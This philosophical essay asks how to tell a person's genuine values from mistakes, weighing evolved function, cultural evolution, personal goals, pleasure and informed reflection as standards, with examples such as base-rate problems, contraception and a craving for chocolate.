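All these writers would agree with Goetz that a person's choices reveal her values only if we assume something about how she makes mistakes, but they disagree about what follows. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a program needs such assumptions and suggest looking for them. Economists who purify preferences think they already have one, namely that a person who reasoned correctly would be consistent. Infante and colleagues are closer to Goetz, since they see no general reason to expect a person's preferences to stay the same in every context. But they still distinguish the household's mistake about its energy bill from Joe's changing taste for cake, while Goetz alone concludes that there is no principled distinction to find.

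The theorem does not support that conclusion because, as with Quine's rabbit, there may be a fact that behaviour doesn't reveal. Goetz also needs the claim that nothing inside a person could settle the matter, which the theorem doesn't address.

If the theorem were a complete account of what we can know, it would also undermine Goetz's own examples. He says that people like sex, sugar and fat, and that men enjoy violence. Behaviour alone is equally compatible with people hating all of these and being extremely bad at avoiding them. Goetz presumably rejects that interpretation because, like everyone else, he assumes that people tend to seek what they like and know something about what they feel. These assumptions about the planner are reasonable, but once he relies on them, he can't object to separating preferences from mistakes merely because doing so requires assumptions.

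## Evolved function as the standard of error

Behaviour alone does not show which of a person's choices are mistakes, so identifying them requires another standard. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argued in 2021 that evolved function provides "principled, nonarbitrary criteria for judging rationality". If they are right, and the same criteria apply to values, then Goetz was wrong to say that there is no principled line to draw.

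Cosmides and Tooby start from the idea that a choice is rational when it is well designed for achieving a goal. Eating charcoal is a poor way to satisfy hunger but a good response to having swallowed poison, so we can't judge the choice without knowing the goal. Psychologists usually judge reasoning by the rules of logic and probability, but people developed those rules recently, for purposes such as science. Cosmides and Tooby think these are the wrong goals to measure the mind against, because the mind was shaped instead by problems that our ancestors faced repeatedly, such as finding food and detecting cheats. They consider a mental mechanism rational if it is well suited to solving its ancestral problem with the information available at the time.

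### Proper and actual domains

In 1994 the anthropologist Dan Sperber introduced a distinction that makes this standard easier to apply. A mechanism's proper domain is the information it evolved to process, and its actual domain is everything that sets it off. Cosmides and Tooby give the example of ground squirrels, which make a particular alarm call when they see a hawk overhead, and also when a zoologist flies a drone with a hawk's silhouette. Real hawks are the call's proper domain, while its actual domain also includes the drone.

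Whether the squirrel has made an error depends on what we are judging. The call is a false alarm, because there is no hawk. But the mechanism behind it may be excellent, because for the squirrel's ancestors a hawk-shaped thing in the sky was nearly always a hawk. Samuels, Stich and Bishop, in *Ending the Rationality Wars*, likewise separate people's judgements from the mechanisms that produce them. They list four standards for assessing each: the rules of logic and probability, accuracy in the actual domain, accuracy in the proper domain, and optimality. They argue that once we distinguish these eight kinds of assessment, evolutionary psychologists and their opponents hardly disagree about how rational people are.

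### Apple trees and medical tests

Much of that dispute concerned base rates, meaning how common something is before we look at a particular case. In 1978 Casscells and colleagues described to staff and students at Harvard Medical School a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that wrongly gives a positive result for 5 per cent of healthy people. They asked how likely it was that someone who tested positive had the disease. The correct answer is about 2 per cent. Samuels and colleagues report that only 18 per cent of the group came close to it, and 45 per cent answered 95 per cent.

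Cosmides and Tooby rewrote the problem using numbers of people, and 76 per cent of their subjects got it right. Out of 1,000 people, one has the disease and tests positive, and about 50 healthy people also test positive, so only about 1 in 51 people who test positive is ill. Cosmides and Tooby also stated that the test never misses the disease, which readers of the original had to assume. That may account for some of the improvement. But when they compared versions, asking for the answer as a frequency made the largest difference, followed closely by giving the information as frequencies.

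They explain this by what our ancestors could observe. Nobody on the savannah read that 4 per cent of trees were apple trees, but people could count the trees they passed. Suppose you walk through an orchard of 125 trees and see 50 with red fruit, of which 5 are apple trees and 45 are cherry trees. The chance that a tree with red fruit is an apple tree is then

$$\frac{5}{5+45}=10\%$$

Apple trees are rare in the orchard, so you have counted few of them and don't need to think about the base rate separately. Cosmides and Tooby call such counts natural frequencies. They compare percentages to the orange light of sodium street lamps, which makes a car that looks green at noon and at sunset look brown. We don't conclude from this that human colour vision is badly designed, and they think we should be equally reluctant to conclude from mistakes with percentages that people reason badly about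 probability.

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who led the research on heuristics and biases, replied that they had themselves discovered that frequencies help, and that they had never claimed people always reason badly. They explained that frequencies cue people to think about how many cases fall into each group. Samuels and colleagues add that evolutionary psychologists can't claim to improve people's answers unless the earlier answers were worse, and that evolutionary psychologists use probability theory to measure the improvement.

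This reply succeeds for the answers but not for the mechanisms. A doctor who tells a healthy patient that he is 95 per cent likely to be ill has frightened him for no good reason, and it doesn't help him that her mind is good at counting. Evolved function explains why she went wrong and suggests teaching her to turn percentages into numbers of people, but we need probability theory to know that she went wrong.

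### Six hundred lives

Cosmides and Tooby also reinterpret one of Tversky and Kahneman's best-known experiments. Participants chose between two programmes for fighting a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. Under programme A, 400 people would die. Under programme B, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. About 80 per cent chose B. Other participants read that A would save 200 people, while B had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. About 70 per cent of them chose A, although only the wording had changed. Expected utility theory allows someone to prefer either programme, but not to switch between them because of the wording.

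Biologists who study foraging have a theory that might explain the switch. Suppose a bird can feed in either of two places that each yield about 200 seeds a day on average. One yields close to 200 every day, while the other varies from 50 to 400. A bird that needs 100 seeds to survive until tomorrow should choose the steady place. A bird that needs 300 should choose the variable one, because it would certainly starve at the steady one.

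The same reasoning applies to the disease if people feel that they must save at least some number of lives, $n$, between 1 and 600:

$$P(\text{A saves enough})=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } n\le 200\\ 0 & \text{if } n>200\end{cases}\qquad\quad P(\text{B saves enough})=\tfrac{1}{3}$$

Someone whose target is 200 or fewer should choose A, and someone with a higher target should choose B. Cosmides and Tooby cite evidence that reading about 400 deaths makes people set a higher target than reading about 200 survivors. Each group would then be choosing sensibly for its own target.

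But the theory doesn't solve the puzzle. The bird's need is a fact about its body and doesn't depend on how anyone describes the seeds. Similarly, the number of people worth saving doesn't obviously depend on whether a sentence mentions the living or the dead. A target also makes less sense for lives than for seeds, since a bird that finds 299 of the 300 seeds it needs may die, whereas saving 199 people is nearly as good as saving 200. In ordinary conversation, wording often carries information, and a speaker who dwells on 400 deaths may be hinting that they are unacceptable. But an official who learned that she had chosen B only because of such a hint would probably want to reconsider.

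### From reasoning to values

Moral reactions can have proper and actual domains too. In *Evolutionary Psychology, Moral Heuristics, and the Law*, Cosmides and Tooby propose that selection gave people moral heuristics, rules that produce intuitions about what is fair or who deserves punishment. Each heuristic evolved for one kind of situation in a band of a few dozen people, and it responds to cues that used to indicate that situation. People now live among millions of strangers, where the same cues may appear without the situation. Such a mismatch could show that a reaction is misplaced by the standard of evolved function, but not that it is wrong. In *Knowing Thyself* (2004), they grant that "ought" cannot be derived from "is".

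A well-designed mechanism can also serve badly adapted values. Sripada and Stich argue in *Evolution, culture, and the irrationality of the emotions* that emotions depend on a "value structure", a person's stored goals, values and standards, and that its contents will often be maladaptive. Suppose a young man learns a code of honour that requires him to fight anyone who insults his family. His anger may work exactly as it did in his ancestors, but under the code he fights so many people that he dies at twenty. We could not learn whether the code is at fault by examining how anger evolved.

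Roger Dearnaley applies the evolutionary standard to values more directly. In *2.5. Evolution and Ethics*, he observes that goals are absent from chemistry and pervasive in psychology, so they must first appear in biology, which lies between the two. He concludes that "evolution is the source of ethics". He admits that this leaves out an ordinary sense of "ought", in which a moral rule has authority over us, and says he is not interested in discussing it. He uses "ought" as an engineer does when saying that a bridge ought to have thicker beams.

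An engineer's claim that a bridge ought to have thicker beams gives people a reason to act because they want the bridge to stay up. If they planned to demolish it soon, the thicker beams would be a waste of money. Similarly, advice about how to raise one's fitness matters to people who want to raise it, and judging by the Uppsala families, few people act as though they do.

Dearnaley's later post, *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, defines human values as the evolved adaptations that determine which outcomes people prefer. Some concern the individual and close relatives, while others, such as a sense of fairness, let people live together. He doesn't claim that these values rank every possible outcome. Killing everyone clearly violates them, but they hardly bear on the geography of Jupiter's moons. He concedes that much of evolutionary psychology still consists of plausible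 but untested stories.

Dearnaley's "theory of errors", which is meant to show when people are wrong about their values, is hard to apply to the case of sugar. He imagines an AI telling people, "Some of your values are maladaptive in your current environment", and asking whether to respect those values or the ones people would have if they were better adapted. He says that evolutionary psychology "doesn't really answer this question". He suggests that the AI should work out what people would say if they knew more, thought faster and were somewhat more evolved, among other improvements. Apart from the condition about being more evolved, this is close to reflective endorsement. He uses evolution to identify which dispositions might be errors, then mostly relies on people's considered judgement to decide which to keep.

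Dearnaley is firmer about sympathy for machines. He argues that moral concern evolved for dealing with other evolved creatures that might become allies, so people who extend it to AI systems are making a category error that lowers their fitness. One commenter replied that a sentient being's suffering matters without qualification, and that they would not want to turn off this conviction even if it were an error in evolutionary terms. Dearnaley may be right that such concern is dangerous, which would be a reason for anyone to be careful. But describing what moral concern evolved for doesn't show that the commenter is confused about their own values. Ruth, who knowingly gives money to strangers in the public goods game, could give him the same answer.

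### Hanson on adaptive cultures

In 2010, Robin Hanson replied to Goetz that deciding which human features should last was a key problem. He now has a proposal about it, which treats cultures as subject to natural selection, since people copy behaviour from one another and some cultures spread while others disappear. In the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he pictures each culture as a point that survives only inside an "adaptive region". The region moves as the world changes, and the points also wander. Selection keeps some points inside if there are many points, those outside die off quickly, and neither the points nor the region moves too fast.

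Hanson thinks these conditions held in 1700, when there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, most of them close to famine or war, and the world economy took about a thousand years to double. Since then, nations have absorbed the villages, and educated people everywhere now share much the same values. Cultures now rarely die, and *Five Slogans Re Cultural Drift* (Hanson 2026) puts the economy's doubling time at twenty years. Hanson worries about basic values, which are hard to vary locally because people punish those who depart from them, but not about habits that a single company can vary, because companies still compete. He advises people to "change hows but not whys", and gives falling fertility as the clearest sign that culture is decaying.

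Cosmides and Tooby ask whether a mechanism suits the problem that shaped it, whereas he asks whether a culture will survive from now on. A taste for honey could meet their standard but not his. His argument doesn't require anyone to care about fitness for its own sake. He tells readers who value democracy, gender equality or open inquiry that these will last only if they become part of cultures that survive, because "only adaptive cultures last." He notes that the Amish and the Haredim are doubling in number every twenty years, which would make them 32 times as numerous after a century.

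If Hanson's forecast is right, that gives people who want their values to last a reason to worry about birth rates. But he also says that people inherit culture from many others besides their parents, so a culture with few children could survive by winning converts. Wanting a value to last is also different from thinking it correct because it lasts. Hanson says that the features his readers may want to keep were rare in earlier cultures. If we judged values by how long they had survived under harsh selection, we should trust the beating of children more than the objection to it.

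The economist Friedrich Hayek defended capitalism as a product of cultural evolution. In *More Fatal Conceits*, Hanson asks why, if cultural evolution is now moving people away from capitalism, we should not conclude that less capitalism is more adaptive. He answers that selection has become too weak to test recent changes. This is a principled reason for treating old and new values differently, but it concerns only which values are likely to help a culture survive. According to Hanson's *Skinner, Stewart, Wilson on Deliberate Culture* (2026), John Stewart's *Evolution's Arrow* (2000) goes further by urging people to change their own psychology so that they value adaptation, which suggests that they do not value it already.

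Hanson anticipates that people's consciences will object, and he argues in *Your Conscience Is Not A Moral Oracle* that we should stop treating conscience as direct evidence about morality. A conscience formed by a failing culture might fail too, and strong feeling does not guarantee being right. But anyone who instead judges morals by the success of societies must explain why success is evidence of morality and not only of power. This seems hard to do without relying on some moral conviction.

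### Whose problem, and which one?

Cosmides and Tooby say that nothing justifies judging the mind by goals that people adopted only recently. We can also ask what justifies judging it by the problems our ancestors faced. A woman choosing a treatment wants to know her chances of recovery, and her ancestors' need to find fruit doesn't matter to her.

Defenders of evolved function as the standard of error can reply that it is the right standard for finding out how the mind works, and it has had some success there. Fewer than 25 per cent of people pick out exactly the right cases when they have to check whether all swans are white, but 65 to 80 per cent do so when they have to check whether people who borrowed a car filled its tank, as we would expect if selection favoured an ability to catch cheats. Defenders can add that a heart that doesn't pump is diseased whatever its owner thinks. Both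 replies are fair, but they support a standard for whether a mechanism works properly, and a mechanism can work properly while getting someone things she doesn't want.

It is also unclear which function to use, as the frog's signal showed. The taste for sweetness could be for detecting sugar, obtaining energy, staying healthy or leaving descendants. When an overfed person enjoys a slice of cake, the taste performs the first two functions but fails at the third. Cosmides and Tooby would probably examine what problem the taste solved and what information it could use. That rules out some functions, since a tongue can detect sugar but not the risk of diabetes. More than one function remains, however, and someone who objects to eating cake will naturally choose one at which the taste fails.

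A trait's function can also change, so biologists have to decide how far back to look. Many adults can digest milk because selection favoured the ability within roughly the last 10,000 years, so ancient hunters are not our only relevant ancestors. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith suggested in 1994 that a trait's function is whatever explains why selection has kept it recently. This avoids assigning a trait a function it lost long ago, but "recently" has no exact length. If moths in lit towns lose their tendency to circle lamps over the next thousand generations, avoiding lamps will at some point become part of the function of their steering, but no single generation will mark the change.

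### The standard applied to the earlier cases

The table uses the most plausible function for each disposition, though several are disputed.

| Disposition | Likely function | Verdict by evolved function | Surprising? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A moth's flight near a lamp | Staying upright | Sound reflex, outside its proper domain | No |
| Sexual desire with contraception | Conceiving children | Fails | Yes, since most people see no error |
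| Taste for sweetness | Obtaining energy | Succeeds with cake, fails with diet cola | Yes, since dieters think the reverse |
| Fear of snakes | Avoiding dangerous bites | Sound, even with many false alarms | Partly, since it can rest on a false belief |
| Kindness to strangers | Gaining help in return | Sound as a policy, though some gifts bring nothing back | Partly, since Dawkins calls such gifts mistakes |
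| Violence | Winning status and mates | Succeeds if the attacker gains by it | Yes, since his victims don't matter |
| Sorting people by race | Tracking alliances | Fails where race doesn't predict who is on whose side | Only in the reason, since unfairness plays no part |

Someone could reach these verdicts without first consulting her own likes and dislikes, so they have the real advantage of avoiding Goetz's charge of circularity. But Goetz could answer that he had already considered always siding with evolution and rejected it because of contraception. The row on violence gives a stronger reason to reject it. Under this standard, a successful raider's violence is not an error, but a mother who gives her child a sugar-free drink on a hot day is indulging a taste that has failed to serve its function.

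A defender could say that the table shows only whether each mechanism is working, and leave it to people to decide what to do about it. This would remove most of the surprises, but the defender could no longer claim to have found what separates values from mistakes. Keith Stanovich and Richard West instead judge reasoning by the person's own goals, which is roughly the standard Dearnaley resorted to when he had to decide about sugar.

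## The person's own goals and reflection as the standard

The psychologists Stanovich and West argue that a disposition is an error when it defeats the person's own goals, even if it helps spread the person's genes. They therefore reject the standard that Cosmides and Tooby defend. Their chapter on the dispute is *Evolutionary versus instrumental goals: How evolutionary psychology misconceives human rationality* (2003).

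### Genes, persons and a Mars rover

A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, but its death can protect relatives in the hive that carry the same genes. Stanovich and West say that this doesn't harm the bee's own interests, because it has none. A bee that could make plans and wanted to stay alive might decide not to sting. They think people are like that second bee.

They explain how this could have happened with the example of a Mars rover. Radio signals take many minutes to travel to Mars and back, so engineers can't steer the rover around each rock. They have to give it general goals and let it work out the details. Natural selection likewise couldn't give people an instruction for every situation, so people inherited general goals, such as enjoying sex, and the intelligence to pursue them. A couple using contraception can achieve that goal without reproducing, even though people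 evolved the goal because it led to reproduction.

Stanovich and West connect this conflict to two kinds of thinking. System 1 is fast and automatic, and they think it mostly does what used to spread genes. System 2 is slow and deliberate, and they think it mostly serves the goals of the whole person. The two usually lead to the same action, as when someone jumps out of the way of a falling branch.

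Their evidence comes from differences between people. When they gave the same people both versions of the problem about 600 lives, most answered consistently, and those who did had higher cognitive ability. They also asked 150 people about Linda, an outspoken woman who had been concerned with social justice as a student. Of these, 121 ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller", which can't be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The other 29 averaged 82 points higher on the SAT, an American college entrance test.

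Stanovich and West suggest that people's System 1 response is to take the description of Linda as a hint, as they would in conversation, and that abler people more often override this response. But the psychologist Klaus Oberauer objected that understanding hints helps a person as much as it helps her genes. His objection seems right. The experiment may show that some people correct a quick answer, but it doesn't show that the answer served their genes against their own interests. Contraception is better evidence that what benefits people can conflict with what benefits their genes.

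Over and Evans (2000), in *Rational distinctions and adaptations*, accept that what is good for genes can differ from what is good for a person. They ask how System 2 could have evolved if it serves the person's goals over the genes'. They also note that selection tends to remove genetic variation in useful traits. Nearly everyone learns to speak, for example, and when a child doesn't, the cause may be severe neglect. Differences in intelligence depend much more on genes, which suggests that System 2 may not be an adaptation. But Over and Evans think that a basic form of it helped our ancestors to reproduce, and that clever people's inventions then benefited everyone, so the cleverest had no more children than their neighbours.

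Stanovich and West reply that people who pursued their own goals usually spread their genes too. Suppose we scored many ways of behaving by how much they benefit the person and how much they benefit the genes, and the two scores had a correlation of 0.8. Selection for the genes' benefit would then favour minds that were good at serving the person. Even among ways of behaving that were equally good for the genes, the benefit to the person would still vary. On standard statistical assumptions, the share of its variation that remained would be

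$$1-0.8^2=0.36$$

The correlation is only an illustration, but the reply answers the objection. A flexible mind could spread because it helped genes on average, even if its owner sometimes used it to avoid having children.

### The person's goals are evolved too

It is harder to say which goals belong to the person. In *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), Stanovich compares people to robots that genes built and that can now rebel. *What drives the human*, Prospect's review of the book, says that couples who use contraception pursue "our own goal of pleasure". But the goal of pleasure has as much evolutionary history as any other.

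Another review, Metapsychology's *The Robot's Rebellion*, uses the example of a burger with more fat than a person needs in a day. It suggests that we can overrule our built-in desire for fat with a desire that really serves us, such as the desire for a healthy body and a long life. But people presumably want to stay alive partly because ancestors with that desire left more descendants. The extra fat probably doesn't help the eater's genes today either. Two of her evolved preferences conflict, but the image of a robot rebelling against its makers makes this look like a conflict between her and something else.

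Stanovich and West can accept this and keep their standard. A goal can be a woman's own because she holds it and acts on it, wherever it came from, just as her language is her own although she learned it from her parents. But their standard then gives her no way to choose when two of her own goals conflict. If she wants both the burger and a long life, either choice goes against one of her goals.

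Some goals also seem bad for the person who has them. Metapsychology gives the example of an addict who wants to keep taking drugs. Scattered Thoughts' *Notes on The Robot's Rebellion* (2018) points out that goals people learn from others can be even more dangerous than inherited ones, because an idea can spread even if it kills the people who hold it. A suicide bomber, for example, would be better off following his inherited fear of death than the cause he has adopted.

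In *How Can Science Help Us Make Better Choices?* (Big Questions Online), Stanovich distinguishes a narrow kind of rationality, which takes a person's desires as given, from a broad kind, which evaluates them. He says Hitler might count as rational by the narrow standard, as long as he pursued his grotesque desires consistently. The broad standard needs a way to evaluate desires, and two obvious candidates are how much pleasure they bring and whether the person approves of them on reflection.

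### Happiness that fades

Goetz thought people excuse contraception because they think their true preferences are the ones that trigger "positive qualia", or pleasant experiences. If pleasure shows what people value, it should last as long as they have what they value. But the great happiness of lottery winners and the great unhappiness of people who become paralysed are both said to be temporary.

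Goetz explains this by proposing that happiness depends on how fast things are improving, not on how good they are. If $u(t)$ is how well a person's life is going at time $t$, her happiness is $h(t)=k\,u'(t)$, where $k$ is a positive constant. Her total happiness over a period of length $T$ is then

$$\int_0^T h(t)\,dt=k\,[u(T)-u(0)]$$

so it depends only on where she starts and where she ends up. Suppose her life is now at level 5. She could spend a year travelling, at level 8, and come home to a life at level 4. Or she could spend it on a hard course, at level 4, and finish at level 7. She would have a better year travelling, but her total happiness would be $-k$, compared with $2k$ for the course. Someone who chased happiness would take the course and be better off in later years. Goetz therefore regards fading happiness as a useful heuristic and not a bias.

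Luis Rayo and Gary Becker (2007) reached a related result by treating happiness as a measuring instrument with limited range and precision. Suppose a forager's happiness runs from 0 to 10 and she can't notice differences of less than 1. If the scale covers every harvest from 0 to 100 baskets, a place that yields 52 feels like 5.2 and one that yields 58 feels like 5.8, so she can't tell which is better. If the scale covers only harvests from 50 to 60, the same two places feel like 2 and 8, and she chooses easily. When she moves to a valley that yields 70 to 80, the scale has to move too. A harvest of 75 then feels like 5, although she is eating much better than before.

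In Rayo and Becker's model, a person's happiness depends on how she is doing compared with a changing reference point, which can reflect her own past or her neighbours' success. If the reference point is only what she had last time, the model is close to Goetz's proposal.

The evidence that happiness fades is weaker than commonly believed. In the classic study, Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman (1978) asked people to rate their present happiness from 0 to 5. The average was 4.00 for 22 lottery winners, 3.82 for 22 other people and 2.96 for 29 people who had been paralysed in accidents. The accident victims were clearly less happy than the others, and nobody had measured any group's happiness beforehand.

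Later studies found changes that lasted:

- **Lottery winners.** Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020) surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than similar players, and the difference did not shrink over time. The effect on how happy they felt was smaller.
- **People who became disabled.** Richard Lucas (2007) used surveys that had followed 679 Germans and 272 Britons from before they became disabled. Their life satisfaction fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations and recovered little. Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee (2008) estimated that people recovered about 30 to 50 per cent of the loss, depending on how severe the disability was.

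Happiness probably responds to both changes and lasting conditions, so Goetz's formula is too simple. But if pleasure fades even partly after a change, that is a problem for anyone who measures value by pleasure. A woman who recovers from a serious illness may be delighted for a month and then rarely think about her health. She still values it, as she would discover if she became ill again.

### Wanting more than pleasant experiences

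Goetz did not think that values are about pleasure either. He writes in his post that "nobody even really cares about qualia", and that people don't argue about whose experiences are better. He also doubts that helping small animals produces a special feeling. Someone who helps a bird with a broken wing probably gets the same warm glow that many other things could produce. If so, we can't infer from the glow that she cared about the bird.

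Robert Nozick made a similar point in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give a person any experiences she liked while she floated in a tank. He thought most people would refuse to spend their lives in it. Felipe De Brigard (2010) suggested that people refuse partly because they are attached to the life they already have. When he asked students to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine, about half chose to stay. The other half would still give up a pleasant life for a real one they knew nothing about.

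A father who pays for life insurance every month wants his children to be secure after his death, when he will experience nothing. He might enjoy the thought that they will be safe, but he wouldn't accept a pill that gave him the same feeling and left them with no money. Pleasure is therefore some evidence of what a person values, but it can't be the whole standard.

### Desires about desires

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed that the ability to have desires about their own desires sets people apart. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire. Frankfurt called a creature that doesn't care which of its desires it acts on a "wanton", and he included animals and small children in this group. Philosophy for Life's *Keith Stanovich and The Robot's Rebellion* describes how Stanovich uses this idea, with the example of a heroin addict who would prefer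 not to prefer heroin.

Stanovich adds that people should try to make the two levels agree. In *Higher-order preferences and the master rationality motive* (2008), he distinguishes the ability to form preferences about one's preferences from the motive to examine them. His example in Big Questions Online is a man who sees a documentary about Pakistani children who sew footballs instead of going to school. Two weeks later, the man avoids the more expensive ball made by unionised workers, although he would prefer not to prefer the cheaper one. He could make his preferences consistent by training himself to stop preferring the cheaper ball or by ceasing to mind that he prefers it.

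A preference about one's own preferences does not obviously deserve priority, even if it is more thoughtful. A careful saver whose friends tease her may wish that she enjoyed spending as they do, and that wish may be less sensible than her preference for saving. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about desires is still only a desire. If it needs no further approval, it is unclear why the original desire needed any. Bayesian Investor's *Rebelling Against Our Genes* (2007) credits Stanovich with explaining why there is no easy rule for deciding whether a desire for sugar or the wish not to crave it deserves priority.

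### What an informed person would want

Richard Brandt and Peter Railton gave reflection more authority by requiring it to be informed by the relevant facts. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt calls a desire rational if it would survive repeated, vivid attention to the relevant information. A man who wants to be a surgeon only because he imagines constant gratitude might lose the desire once he pictured the hours and the paperwork. But vivid attention can also destroy a desire that isn't based on a mistake. Someone who pictured the digestion of every meal in detail might lose his appetite, but that wouldn't show he was wrong to want dinner.

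In Railton's 1986 version, the standard is what a fully informed version of a person would want the actual person to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. If he knew, he would want his uninformed self to want clear fluids instead. The informed Lonnie is only an adviser, so what he wants for himself doesn't matter. For example, he knows everything and doesn't need a guidebook, but he can still want the actual Lonnie to have one.

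Yudkowsky applied a similar idea to everyone at once in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), one of Goetz's main targets. Someone who asks for box A because she thinks it contains a diamond would want box B if she knew the diamond was there. Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together, and then act where those wishes agreed.

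Goetz says that extrapolating human values into a different environment "gives an error message". Yudkowsky's proposal partly answers this objection, because the AI is supposed to hold back where it can't predict people's wishes or where those wishes conflict. But the AI would have little to do if extrapolation failed on most of the important questions.

Goetz also asked whether people would go on changing while the AI followed the wishes it had extrapolated from them. Another commenter, Lucas Sloan, answered that he would be glad to prevent some changes. He didn't want future people to approve of torturing toddlers, which might happen if people who liked doing it had the most children. He added that if people want their values to be able to change, an AI that followed their wishes would allow it. This is a reasonable answer, though it relies on present people to judge which changes are acceptable.

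### Hostile hardware

Matt Simpson disowned his urge to attack other males and described himself as running on "hostile hardware". But his reflex to pull his hand from a hot stove happened to suit his values, and he described his impulse to run from anything snake-like as a minor annoyance. Thom Blake replied that he considered himself to be his entire system, along with his smartphone and car.

Goetz warned Simpson against discarding the values that Simpson was ashamed of. He compared them to the "special teams" in American football, except that special teams play only at particular moments, such as kicks, while these values "vote all the time". He admitted that he was speculating, but there is some evidence for a similar idea. Antonio Damasio described patients with damage to the front of the brain who had normal intelligence but blunted emotions and made disastrous decisions in everyday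 life. Someone who wishes to be free of anxiety might not realise how often it has stopped him from signing a bad contract.

This is a good reason not to remove a disposition in a hurry. It is not an objection to Railton's standard, because a fully informed Simpson would know about the rare situations in which he needed his aggression, and he might decide to keep it in a weaker form. It counts more strongly against relying on what Simpson disowns today, since he has probably not thought of those situations.

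### Objections to reflection

A person has to use some of her values to examine others, and the ones she uses may be faulty too. Stanovich accepts this and borrows an image from the philosopher Otto Neurath. Sailors who can't bring their boat ashore can still repair it at sea by standing on some planks while they replace others. They may be standing on a rotten plank, but they can replace that one later. Vavova's reply to debunking arguments works the same way.

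Facts also help. *Stanovich on CEV* discusses someone who thinks it is good to believe that smoking is bad, and a commenter replies that the obvious next question is whether smoking is bad. That depends on what smoke does to lungs, which people can't learn by examining their own attitudes. Facts can't settle how much a long life matters compared with a pleasure, but many people who disagree about their own habits have not yet reached that question.

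Reflection can also reach different conclusions depending on where it starts. David Sobel and Connie Rosati argued in the 1990s that nobody could be fully informed about every life she might lead, because she would have to experience them, and each would change how she saw the next. Suppose Daniel is choosing between a fishing village and a city. The city might seem lonely if he tried the village first, and the village might seem dull after the city. His informed self's advice would then depend on which he tried first.

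Defenders of reflection can reply that the order won't always matter. If Daniel would hate gutting fish whichever life he tried first, he has good reason to trust that reaction. Vassar, a critic of Goetz, reported that careful introspection did away with the theories in which he framed his preferences, such as utilitarianism, but generally left intact the preferences he could act on. That is one man's experience, but it suggests that some results of reflection are stable. Where the order does matter, there may be no life that Daniel would prefer on full reflection, and he would still have to choose one.

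Finally, a moth can't reflect on its desires. We could imagine a fully informed adviser to the moth, but an adviser who understood lamps would be very unlike a moth, and it is unclear whose wishes he would be expressing. The best reply is that reflection is a test only for creatures that can have opinions about their own desires. A dog searching for water has a goal, and we can say it made a mistake if it ran to an empty bowl, without asking whether it approves of being thirsty.

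### A craving that its owner disowns

Suppose Helen eats chocolate in bed every night and wishes she didn't crave it. Whether her craving is a mistake depends on the standard we judge it by and on details of her life.

| Helen's situation | By her other goals | By pleasure | By informed reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| She enjoys the chocolate, but it keeps her awake and she performs surgery in the morning | Mistake | No mistake | Mistake, if she cares more about her patients |
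| She enjoys it and wrongly believes that it keeps her awake | No mistake | No mistake | No mistake, though she disowns the craving now |
| It is harmless, but she barely enjoys it | No mistake | Mistake | Probably a mistake |
| It is harmless and she enjoys it, but she thinks eating for pleasure is shameful | No mistake | No mistake | Depends on where her reflection starts |

In the second situation, Frankfurt's unwilling addict and Railton's informed adviser lead to different verdicts. Helen now wants to lose the craving, but she would stop minding it if she learned that her after-dinner coffee was the real cause of her bad nights. She would do well to give up the coffee for a week before taking a drug to suppress her appetite.

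No such experiment will settle the last situation. If Helen spent a year with friends who love food, she might lose her shame and be glad she had, but a year in a strict religious community might make her surer that she was right to feel ashamed. We can't dismiss her shame just because she learned it from her parents, since she may have learned her kindness from them too. She can ask whether she would think less of a friend who ate chocolate in bed. If she wouldn't, she has found a conflict between two of her own values and has a reason to be easier on herself.
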